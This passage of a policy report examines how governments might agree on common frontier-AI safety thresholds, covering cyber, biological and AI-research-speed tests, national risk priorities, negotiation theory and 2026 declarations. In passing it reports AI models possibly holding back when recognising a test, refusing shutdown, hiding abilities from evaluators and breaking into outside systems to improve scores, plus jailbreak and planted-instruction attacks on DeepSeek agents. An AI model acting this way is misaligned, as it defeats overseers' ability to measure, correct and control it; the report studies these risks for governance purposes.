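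If the floor had applied in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to add safeguards. It would now be less useful for distinguishing the leading developers, since two of them had crossed it by then. But it would still require safeguards from any licensee that reached the same ability later and had no cyber threshold of its own.

### When a test stops separating models

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, is saturated when the leading models score close to the maximum. Suppose two models score 98 and 99 on a test with 100 questions. The second could be slightly or vastly better, because the test has no harder questions to show the difference. If a standard set its threshold at 90, both models would cross it, and so would every later one. A regulator who wanted stronger safeguards for the more capable model could not use the test to identify it.

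A test can become too easy within months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a widely used cyber test, because leading models already scored about 93 per cent. The 32-step range will probably become too easy as well, if it hasn't already, since Mythos Preview was finishing it six times in ten in April 2026.

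They also ask that independent groups have confirmed a test's results and that the test measure something close to the real danger. Very few tests qualify. The hacking exercises in Cybench are separate puzzles, so even an unsaturated version would only partly show whether a model could carry out a long attack. The 32-step range is much closer to a real attack, but at the time of writing Anterola and colleagues were still waiting for another group to replicate the institute's results.

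### Why there is no biological floor yet

The companies' wording is most similar for biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a lower threshold at a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise or resources. Anterola and colleagues still could not turn these thresholds into a minimum standard.

One reason is that sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened. Estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success are all experts' judgements about hypothetical events, and nobody can check them against outcomes. Cybercrime, by contrast, leaves records that researchers can use to correct a bad estimate of how often attacks succeed.

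The available tests are also inadequate. Some are saturated, such as a set of long written questions on which models now score near the maximum. Others measure only one stage of an attack. An attacker would have to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one, and a high score on one stage is little evidence about the others.

Anthropic's own trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model, come closest to measuring the whole. Participants' raw scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised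 the trial as a test and held back. Other groups cannot repeat the trials independently.

Anterola and colleagues would like a floor that applies when a simulation based on experts' estimates shows that a model has raised attackers' chance of success by a set factor, such as two, at the stages that now hold them back. The estimates needed for this simulation do not exist yet.

Agreeing on a threshold's wording was not enough to settle whether a model had crossed it. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a given model had crossed its lower threshold. It also said that many existing models had already crossed its upper threshold, for novel weapons, if the wording was read literally. It rewrote the upper threshold on 26 May to match the danger it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026). The new version, which uses world-leading specialists as a comparison, is clearer, but the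 policy names no test, so two licensees could still reach different answers for the same model.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

Nobody has seen the harms that might follow from AI that automates AI research, so Anterola and colleagues instead measure how fast models are improving. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal rate of progress. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's, as of September 2025, is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

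The proposed common floor is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The authors argue that this is equivalent to Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate for a year. Three months at five times the normal rate bring 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the rate brings 24 months' worth, each 12 more than usual. The equivalence holds only for those exact periods. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would make four years' worth of progress and never cross the common floor.

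Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its maintainers can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 in November 2025 to 161 with Mythos Preview 134 days later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor. The standard has to fix the earlier period permanently, because if the "normal" rate rose with recent progress, a steady acceleration might never cross the floor.

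Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic has since declared that it has met its own threshold, in an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

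Outsiders had already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models met the same wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its wider assessment, concluded from that assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as roughly double the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. Measurements with a range that wide cannot settle whether a company is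 above or below 2.

Even at the top of that range, Anthropic would be well short of the common floor. The floor was deliberately set at the least demanding of the companies' thresholds, because every company has in effect already accepted that one. As a result, it would have required nothing from anyone at a time when Anthropic itself believed that AI was about to double the speed of its research.

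The common floor also takes effect late, because it records progress that a company made before its newest model could help with research. A company could stay under the line by delaying a release, so inspectors would need to know when each model finished training. Anthropic's threshold can take effect earlier because it includes expectations, but outsiders cannot easily check those. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A common standard that relied on forecasts would need an inspector whom every licensee trusted to read its forecasts and keep them from its rivals.

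## What different governments mean by AI safety

Governments have to agree on which dangers need a threshold before they can agree on the threshold itself. China, the United States, the European Union and Britain all worry about AI that helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Their other priorities differ, and the American and British governments have both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing bodies.

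| Risk | China | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Cyberattacks** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Loss of control** | Yes | Mainly in bills before Congress | Yes | Yes |
| **Political content** | Central to the binding rules | As foreign influence | Only as harmful manipulation | Outside the testing body's focus |
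| **Discrimination and other rights** | Secondary | Not a federal testing priority | Yes | Outside the testing body's focus |

### China

China's main official list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. Experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it.

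An American official would recognise much of the list. TC260 warned that terrorists might get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and recommended that developers keep such material out of their training data. It wanted people to keep the final say over AI systems, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also worried that criminals would adapt open models, and that AI would sharply reduce the demand for traditional labour.

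The framework is not binding, and China's binding rules have had a different emphasis. Sheehan and Singer write that the main motive for those rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that incites subversion of state power. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can use it to cover both a recipe for a pathogen and a banned political statement.

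TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, gives more space to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores, and it warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. It also lists as a safety risk "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Belfield's plan for an international agency would enforce a safety standard by a method that TC260 counts as a safety risk, because it would deny advanced chips to states whose regulation lacked a certificate.

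Version 3.0 is also voluntary, but Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, takes a more international view. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and Chinese companies and foreign experts contributed. The report does not represent any country's position. It sorts the risks into five areas: crime and misuse, false information, failures of critical systems, gradual social harm, and catastrophe.

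They consider the first three the most pressing today. Their example of false information is a deepfake video that claimed a candidate had withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. Most Western governments would share that worry, which is much narrower than the concerns behind China's domestic content rules. The writers say too little is known about what could trigger a catastrophe, but they still want developers to approach superintelligence cautiously until it is established to be safe and controllable.

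### The United States, Britain and the European Union

CAISI, the American testing body, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed under President Trump. Its work now centres on national security. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to study and publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI must also assess the use of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems contain security flaws or "malign foreign influence".

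CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government evaluate models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a Chinese model with open weights, because it can run the model on chips it rents.

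Britain made a similar change earlier. In February 2025, days after it and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Despite the new name, the institute still studies loss of control.

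The European Union has kept the broader meaning. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. Under this framework, a risk is systemic if a developer could foresee widespread damage to people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, which an AI system can violate without physically hurting anybody. The developer has to examine the four risks named in the Code and any others that its model raises. The EU's AI Act also bans some kinds of social scoring and sets special rules for AI used in hiring.

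A model could therefore satisfy the American and British testers and still cause harm that concerns European regulators. For example, it might provide no useful information about weapons but consistently mark down women's job applications.

### One model, two tests

American and Chinese tests conflict more sharply, because the same answer can pass one and fail the other. For example, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculated a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model agreed with. A higher score means more censorship. The model scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

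Chinese rules push developers in the opposite direction. Under requirements that TC260 published in 2024, a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that its developer had chosen as ones it should refuse, on subjects including subversion and separatism. The model also had to answer nearly all of a second sample, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse everything.

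The United States sets no limit on alignment scores, which CAISI publishes without a pass mark. If it set a maximum of 10 per cent in every language, Kimi K2 Thinking would pass in English and fail in Chinese. Moonshot could lower the Chinese score by training the model to discuss banned subjects openly, but the retrained model would probably then fail in China.

A company that runs its own chatbot can partly avoid this problem by filtering answers in one country and leaving them alone elsewhere. Kimi's English score also suggests that a model can behave quite differently in different languages. DeepSeek V3.1, another Chinese model, showed a smaller gap, matching misleading party talking points in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI used different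 questions for Kimi, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable. Filters in an app don't solve the problem for open weights, because every copy of the model keeps its political bias until somebody retrains it.

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 combined this political test with tests that both governments might accept. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

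TC260 wants models to resist jailbreaks too. Its new framework lists attacks that bypass a model's safeguards and make it produce illegal information. Much more information is illegal in China than in the United States, but the two governments could share a jailbreak test limited to requests that both want models to refuse.

### Disagreements about values, facts and motives

The US and Chinese governments disagree about values when they disagree about whether a chatbot should repeat the party's account of Chinese politics. CAISI could ask ten times as many questions and measure more precisely how closely a chatbot's answers match that account, but the two governments would still disagree about whether a close match was good. How much weight to give privacy or equal treatment against faster development is also a question of values. Evidence can show a policy's drawbacks, which sometimes changes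 people's minds, but it can't settle what a government should value.

A model's capability, by contrast, is a question of fact. DeepSeek's own figures showed its V4 Pro model performing about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale, and Opus 4.6 scored 999. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three-quarters of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

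Most of this dispute comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps make its estimate more credible, but DeepSeek cannot check a private test written by a rival government. Both sides could probably settle most of this disagreement by writing the questions together and keeping them secret from developers.

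Better evidence could also narrow the dispute over loss of control, where governments are unsure what would trigger a disaster and how likely it is. This evidence will come more slowly, since researchers can't gather it by waiting for disasters to happen.

The third kind of disagreement is about motives. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American AI dominating. CAISI's findings covered DeepSeek's prices and popularity as well as its security. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the evaluation was partly sales promotion, even if every number in it was right. American officials have similar grounds to doubt the motives of a Chinese safety committee that objects to US export controls.

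More test results from the same laboratory will do little to reduce this suspicion. Evidence about how a government behaves might do more, especially if the government publishes results that embarrass its own companies or lets the other side choose some of the tests. The British and American institutes provided some evidence of this kind in July 2026, when they jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains no political score and relies heavily on a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. However, they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, and they published no matching result on how well those safeguards work, which a suspicious reader in Beijing would want to see.

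A single dispute often involves all three kinds of disagreement. When CAISI calls a party narrative inaccurate, historians may be able to show whether it is true. But that won't settle whether a chatbot should be free to discuss the subject, or why an American agency is judging such narratives.

### The case for a narrow core

A common standard could leave out most of these disputes. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article carried by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for rules that cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The rules would apply to models that took roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations to train and had abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

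An even narrower core of common standards would cover only biological and cyber misuse, loss of control, and incident reporting. It would leave out mass manipulation because, although China, the EU and the United States all worry about it, they may mean different things by it. A Chinese regulator may be thinking of dissent, a European one of the deception of voters, and an American one of Chinese propaganda.

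The best argument for this core is that these dangers cross borders. If a Chinese model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, Americans may die in the outbreak, and vice versa. Each government therefore gains when the other's developers comply. China gains much less from an American rule on job discrimination. The article adds that international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical measures and then grew.

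Some evidence suggests that Washington and Beijing already share these worries. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. TC260 had warned in 2025 about terrorists' access to weapons knowledge.

Specialists in China also use Western evidence. On loss of control, the World Internet Conference cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of models that got into outside systems during tests. On cyberattacks, it cites the British institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These specialists apparently trust the sources enough to build on them, which is more than politicians' statements suggest.

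The Kimi K3 results show how a narrow core might work. The model completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose would require Moonshot to add safeguards after that single success. TC260's latest framework names the spread of cyberattack ability as a risk, so Chinese officials would have their own reasons to take the result seriously.

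Governments seem to agree on which risks worry them, but much less on what they would require developers to do. Most of this overlap is in non-binding documents. TC260's frameworks are voluntary, and so is the American arrangement of June 2026, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Incident reporting is further behind than the opinion article implies. In the World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

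### Objections to the narrow core

A narrow core of common standards may leave out what a government cares about most. It would not cover political content, which matters to China, or fundamental rights, which matter to the EU. It also would not address who can use frontier models and on what terms, which India and many poorer countries are more concerned about.

Its supporters can answer that the core is only a minimum, and that each state may keep its own rules beyond it. This works fairly well for content and discrimination, because China and the EU can enforce those rules in their own markets, but badly for access to models and chips, which depends on what other states allow. China could ask for looser export controls in return for binding limits on its developers, and present the request as a safety measure, since TC260 already classes supply cut-offs as a safety risk. American officials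 would probably see the request as an attempt to get chips.

The core might also not cover governments' own use of AI. Bessent described a protocol aimed at terrorists and rogue actors, and the World Internet Conference's report excluded military uses. A rule against "cyber misuse" with the same limits would restrain criminals but leave each state free to use the same models against its rivals. Some states already use frontier models to automate attacks.

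Another objection is that governments could agree on a term such as "loss of control" and still test for it differently. Sheehan and Singer point out that for China's leaders, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. An American evaluator might test whether a model obeys an order to shut down. A Chinese evaluator might run the same test but also count it as loss of control if a model keeps giving forbidden political answers after its developer has tried to stop it.

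Biological misuse raises a similar problem. TC260's 2025 framework recommends removing dangerous material from the training data, while American developers try to measure how much their models help people do dangerous work. A developer that filtered its data carefully could pass a data inspection, but its model might still infer the missing steps from ordinary biology and fail a test of how much it helps. A government that accepted foreign approvals would need to know whether they were based on data inspections or on tests of the model.

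"Incident" is just as ambiguous. Under the World Internet Conference's definition, an incident is an event in which AI causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The Geneva article's list includes deception that bypasses safety measures, whether or not anyone suffers harm. If a model deceives its testers and the developer catches it before it causes harm, the developer would have to report an incident under the Geneva list but at most a near miss under the other definition. A hiring system that discriminates against thousands of applicants would be an incident under the World Internet Conference's definition but is not on the Geneva list.

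## Why negotiated standards settle near the weakest acceptable rule

Governments that share a worry about biological weapons or loss of control still have to negotiate how strict the rules will be, and no state has to sign a treaty it dislikes. In a 1980 study of North-East Atlantic fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal wrote that when a rule needs the agreement of every significant party, and each party judges it only on its merits, they usually adopt no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts. He called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

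Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out the conditions for the law to hold. Every state bound by the rule must consent to it. Each state must act on the consequences it expects and care only about its own gains and losses. If the talks fail, each state must go back to deciding for itself. Consent is commonly required. In a database of environmental agreements they cite, members decided by unanimity or consensus in 79 per cent of cases.

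Underdal qualified this in 1998 by adding that a state has a veto in practice only if the others cannot do without it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force without the United States, so even a superpower can lack a veto. If Iceland refused a common standard for frontier AI, hardly anybody's safety would change, but a standard without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant for.

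### Five governments and one rule

Suppose five governments are negotiating how strict a safety standard should be. On a scale where 0 means no common rule, they prefer 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. If they fail to agree, the default is 0. Each government accepts any rule that is closer to its preference than the default is. The government that prefers 2 therefore accepts anything above 0 and below 4, and every government's upper limit is likewise twice its preference.

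| Preferred strictness | Accepts rules below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 |

If all five governments must agree, the strictest rule that can pass is just under 4. If four must agree, they can outvote the government that prefers 2, and the limit rises to just under 6. If three are enough, the limit is just under 10. No government wants a rule that strict, so in practice a majority would choose a weaker one.

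These figures are upper limits, and the result also depends on who drafts the proposal. Under unanimity, if the government that prefers 2 makes the only offer, the others will accept it because they all prefer 2 to nothing.

Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting also matters, and that the stricter rule can win even when both sides have a veto. Suppose the only governments voting are those that prefer 3 and 5, and both must consent. If they vote first on 5, the government that prefers 3 will veto it, because it knows that the other will then accept 3. If they vote first on 3, the government that prefers 5 can veto it and get 5 instead, because the other would rather have 5 than 0.

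### Moving the default

Now suppose the five governments already have a rule of 8, which stays in force until they agree on a new one. Four would prefer 7, but the fifth prefers 8 and vetoes any change, so unanimity now protects the strictest government.

| Governments that must agree | Strictest rule that can pass if the default is 0 | Loosest rule that can pass if the default is 8 |
|---|---|---|
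| **All five** | Just under 4 | None (8 stays) |
| **Four** | Just under 6 | Just over 6 |
| **Three** | Just under 10 | Just over 2 |

The default therefore matters as much as the voting rule. A government that wants a strictness of 8 could get it by persuading the others to let three of the five decide, or by keeping unanimity and starting from a default of 8. Majority voting also makes a strict rule easier to undo, because any three of the five could lower a rule of 8 almost to 2.

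Some treaties require as much agreement to remove a rule as to adopt it. The convention on trade in endangered species requires a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species and another to lift the ban, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could block their removal.

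Governments would first have to agree to a strict default. If someone simply proposed 8, the governments that prefer 2 and 3 would refuse, because 8 is further from what they want than no rule at all. A licensing treaty might avoid this problem by barring licensees from training models above a certain size until members have agreed on a standard for them. Failed talks would then hold back the leading developers, so their home governments would have a strong reason to compromise. States would still have to sign the treaty, but they would probably find that easier while models of that size were some years away and nobody knew whose company would build one first.

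A strict default can also make an outdated rule hard to remove. Hovi and Sprinz describe the "joint decision trap", the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's term for what happens when circumstances change but a single member can keep an old policy in place. Their example is France's continued support for farm subsidies. In AI, a required test could become useless within a year, and one government whose companies had already paid for it could insist on keeping it.

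### High compliance with easy rules

A weak treaty can look successful because its members find it easy to obey. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements with very little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or events outside a government's control, and that help and openness work better than punishment.

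Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A district cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent, and a school board member finds that its orchestras still make few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals waste money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

They therefore ask about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Mediterranean states reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

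Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. In the article's model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and consider cutting them. A 5 per cent cut will last if each threatens to retaliate for two rounds against any cheating. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. So a standard can be weak even when no member is reluctant to accept a stricter one. If all five governments in the earlier example wanted a strictness of 8 but could not catch and punish cheating at that level, they might still settle for 3.

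Trade law supports this argument. Under the old GATT trade agreement, either side in a dispute could block the verdict. When members agreed to deeper rules and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they also made verdicts take effect unless every member rejects them. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the deeper rules without this change.

Downs and colleagues' case is weaker on arms control, because the treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts with little provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have made many of these cuts anyway. That may be right, but any judgement of a treaty's depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without it, so a determined sceptic can call almost any successful treaty shallow.

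The test is still useful for AI. Every developer would have complied in 2026 with the common floor for automated AI research that Anterola and colleagues propose, because it required nothing from any of them.

### Ways out of a weak bargain

Willing governments can pay reluctant ones to accept a stricter rule. In the example, a rule of 5 would leave the government that prefers 2 worse off by 1 point than having no rule. The three governments that prefer 5 or more would each gain 1 point from a rule of 5 instead of 4, so their combined gain would be more than enough to compensate it. The European Community did something similar in the 1980s when it negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants. Britain was the most reluctant member and had a veto. The others compensated Britain's allies until Britain was isolated and gave way. The danger is that payments give governments a reason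 to exaggerate their reluctance. The government that prefers 3 would accept a rule of 5 without payment, but it may pretend otherwise once it sees its neighbour being paid.

Negotiators can also link the standard to another issue. In the 1970s Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, tied arms control to trade and to Soviet conduct abroad. Exchanging looser chip controls for binding AI safety rules would work the same way. But a quarrel over one issue can then block agreement on the other. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

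Another way is to give members different duties. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that reluctant members weaken a treaty for everyone only if all members must adopt the same policy. The Kyoto Protocol set a separate limit on emissions for each member, and the ozone treaty in effect did the same. If the five governments could each take on a different level, the first two might accept just under 4 and just under 6 while the others chose 5, 7 and 8. The average would be almost 6, compared with almost 4 under a single rule.

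This works well for greenhouse gases, where the harm depends on total emissions, but much less well for AI, because one badly protected model can help a terrorist even if every other developer is careful. Companies would also have a reason to move to the country with the lightest requirements.

The keenest governments can also start without the rest. The six founders of the European Community integrated their economies more closely than some of their neighbours would have accepted, and other countries joined later. In the example, the governments that prefer 5, 7 and 8 could agree on 7 alone. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of GATT and the WTO, found that both increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that their measurable effect eventually disappeared as more countries joined. Gilligan thinks small clubs are a mistake where duties can differ between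 members, since excluding a country gives up whatever it would have contributed. But a common standard for AI is a single rule, and Gilligan agrees that there is a trade-off between depth and membership in that case. The obvious drawback of a small club is that outsiders have no duties at all, and their developers may gain business while the club's developers pay for safeguards.

A club can put pressure on outsiders by restricting trade or supplies. For over twenty years, shipping rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, according to the research that Downs and colleagues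 cite, partly because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

The equivalent for AI would be to deny chips or customers to developers outside the standard. This depends on controlling something the outsiders need. The United States can withhold advanced chips from China. A club of middle-sized countries has much less to withhold from the United States, apart from access to its own markets.

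### Two texts from the autumn of 2026

Two groups of governments tried to move ahead without the United States and China in late 2026. The first text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was published on 21 September. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 and noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing. Other leaders can still join the call.

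The second was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), signed on 9 November by nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither Google, Meta nor any Chinese developer signed.

| | September call | Paris declaration |
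|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 countries |
| **Companies** | None | 9 |
| **Tests before release** | Asks companies to make them mandatory | No specific duty |
| **Outside evaluators** | Asks companies to give them enough access | Companies support them "where appropriate" |
| **Common standards** | Asks governments to develop and coordinate them | Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
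| **Shutdown** | Only a general principle of human control | Companies commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control |
| **Serious incidents** | Asks governments to share reports | Signatories see value in better reporting and in exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| **New international body** | Asks UN members to explore one | Not mentioned |

The call is broader and more demanding, but its signatories promise very little themselves and mostly ask others to act. They want companies to accept mandatory tests, though no company signed the call. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

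The Paris declaration contains actual commitments by several leading developers, though neither text has legal force or a penalty for breaking it. The firmest commitment, on shutdown, covers training and internal use as well as public release. It applies only to models within the company's control, not to copies of open weights that other people have downloaded. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make rival models easier to compare.

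Other clauses add little to what developers were already doing. Developers will support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so by Downs and colleagues' definition that clause has almost no depth. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. This commitment has some substance for Mistral, which the EU's AI Act already binds, but much less for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the United States has no binding federal standard. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

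Underdal's law does not fully explain these texts. With the two most important states absent, the remaining governments could have written something strict but didn't. One likely reason is that most of them host no leading developer, so they have little to regulate and few ways to punish anyone. In Paris, each company could choose whether to sign. The drafters may also have kept the wording mild, hoping that the United States would join later.

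### Bringing in both powers

Britain will try next, as president of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a G20 deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both the United States and China to take part.

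Including the United States and China would make the compact much more useful, since it could then cover nearly all the leading developers. It would also give the two most important governments a veto over the text. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Both governments could sign that without changing anything their developers do, but they would find it harder to accept a named test, a pass mark and a foreign inspector.

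An earlier study, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), was more pessimistic. It found that both powers put national advantage before cooperation, which makes coordination close to impossible for now, and it urged governments to prepare for a crisis that might change their minds. In the five-government example, a crisis that moved the least willing government's preference from 2 to 4 would raise the limit under unanimity from just under 4 to just under 6, because the government that prefers 3 would then be the least willing.

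## Voting rules for adopting and amending standards

One reluctant government can hold all the others to a weak rule only if the voting procedure gives it a veto. International bodies' procedures differ in who may propose a rule, how many votes it needs, when it becomes binding, and what an outvoted member can do.

An imaginary case makes the voting rules easier to compare. Forty states belong to a licensing treaty that requires extra safeguards on any model able to finish all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack. Criminals then use a licensed model to shut down a dozen hospitals. The model had never got past step 24 in tests, so its developer had not been required to add the safeguards. One member proposes making the standard stricter by lowering the threshold to 20 steps, which would cover more models. Thirty states are in favour, seven are against and three abstain. One of the seven is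 home to a leading developer.

### Consensus in the autonomous-weapons talks

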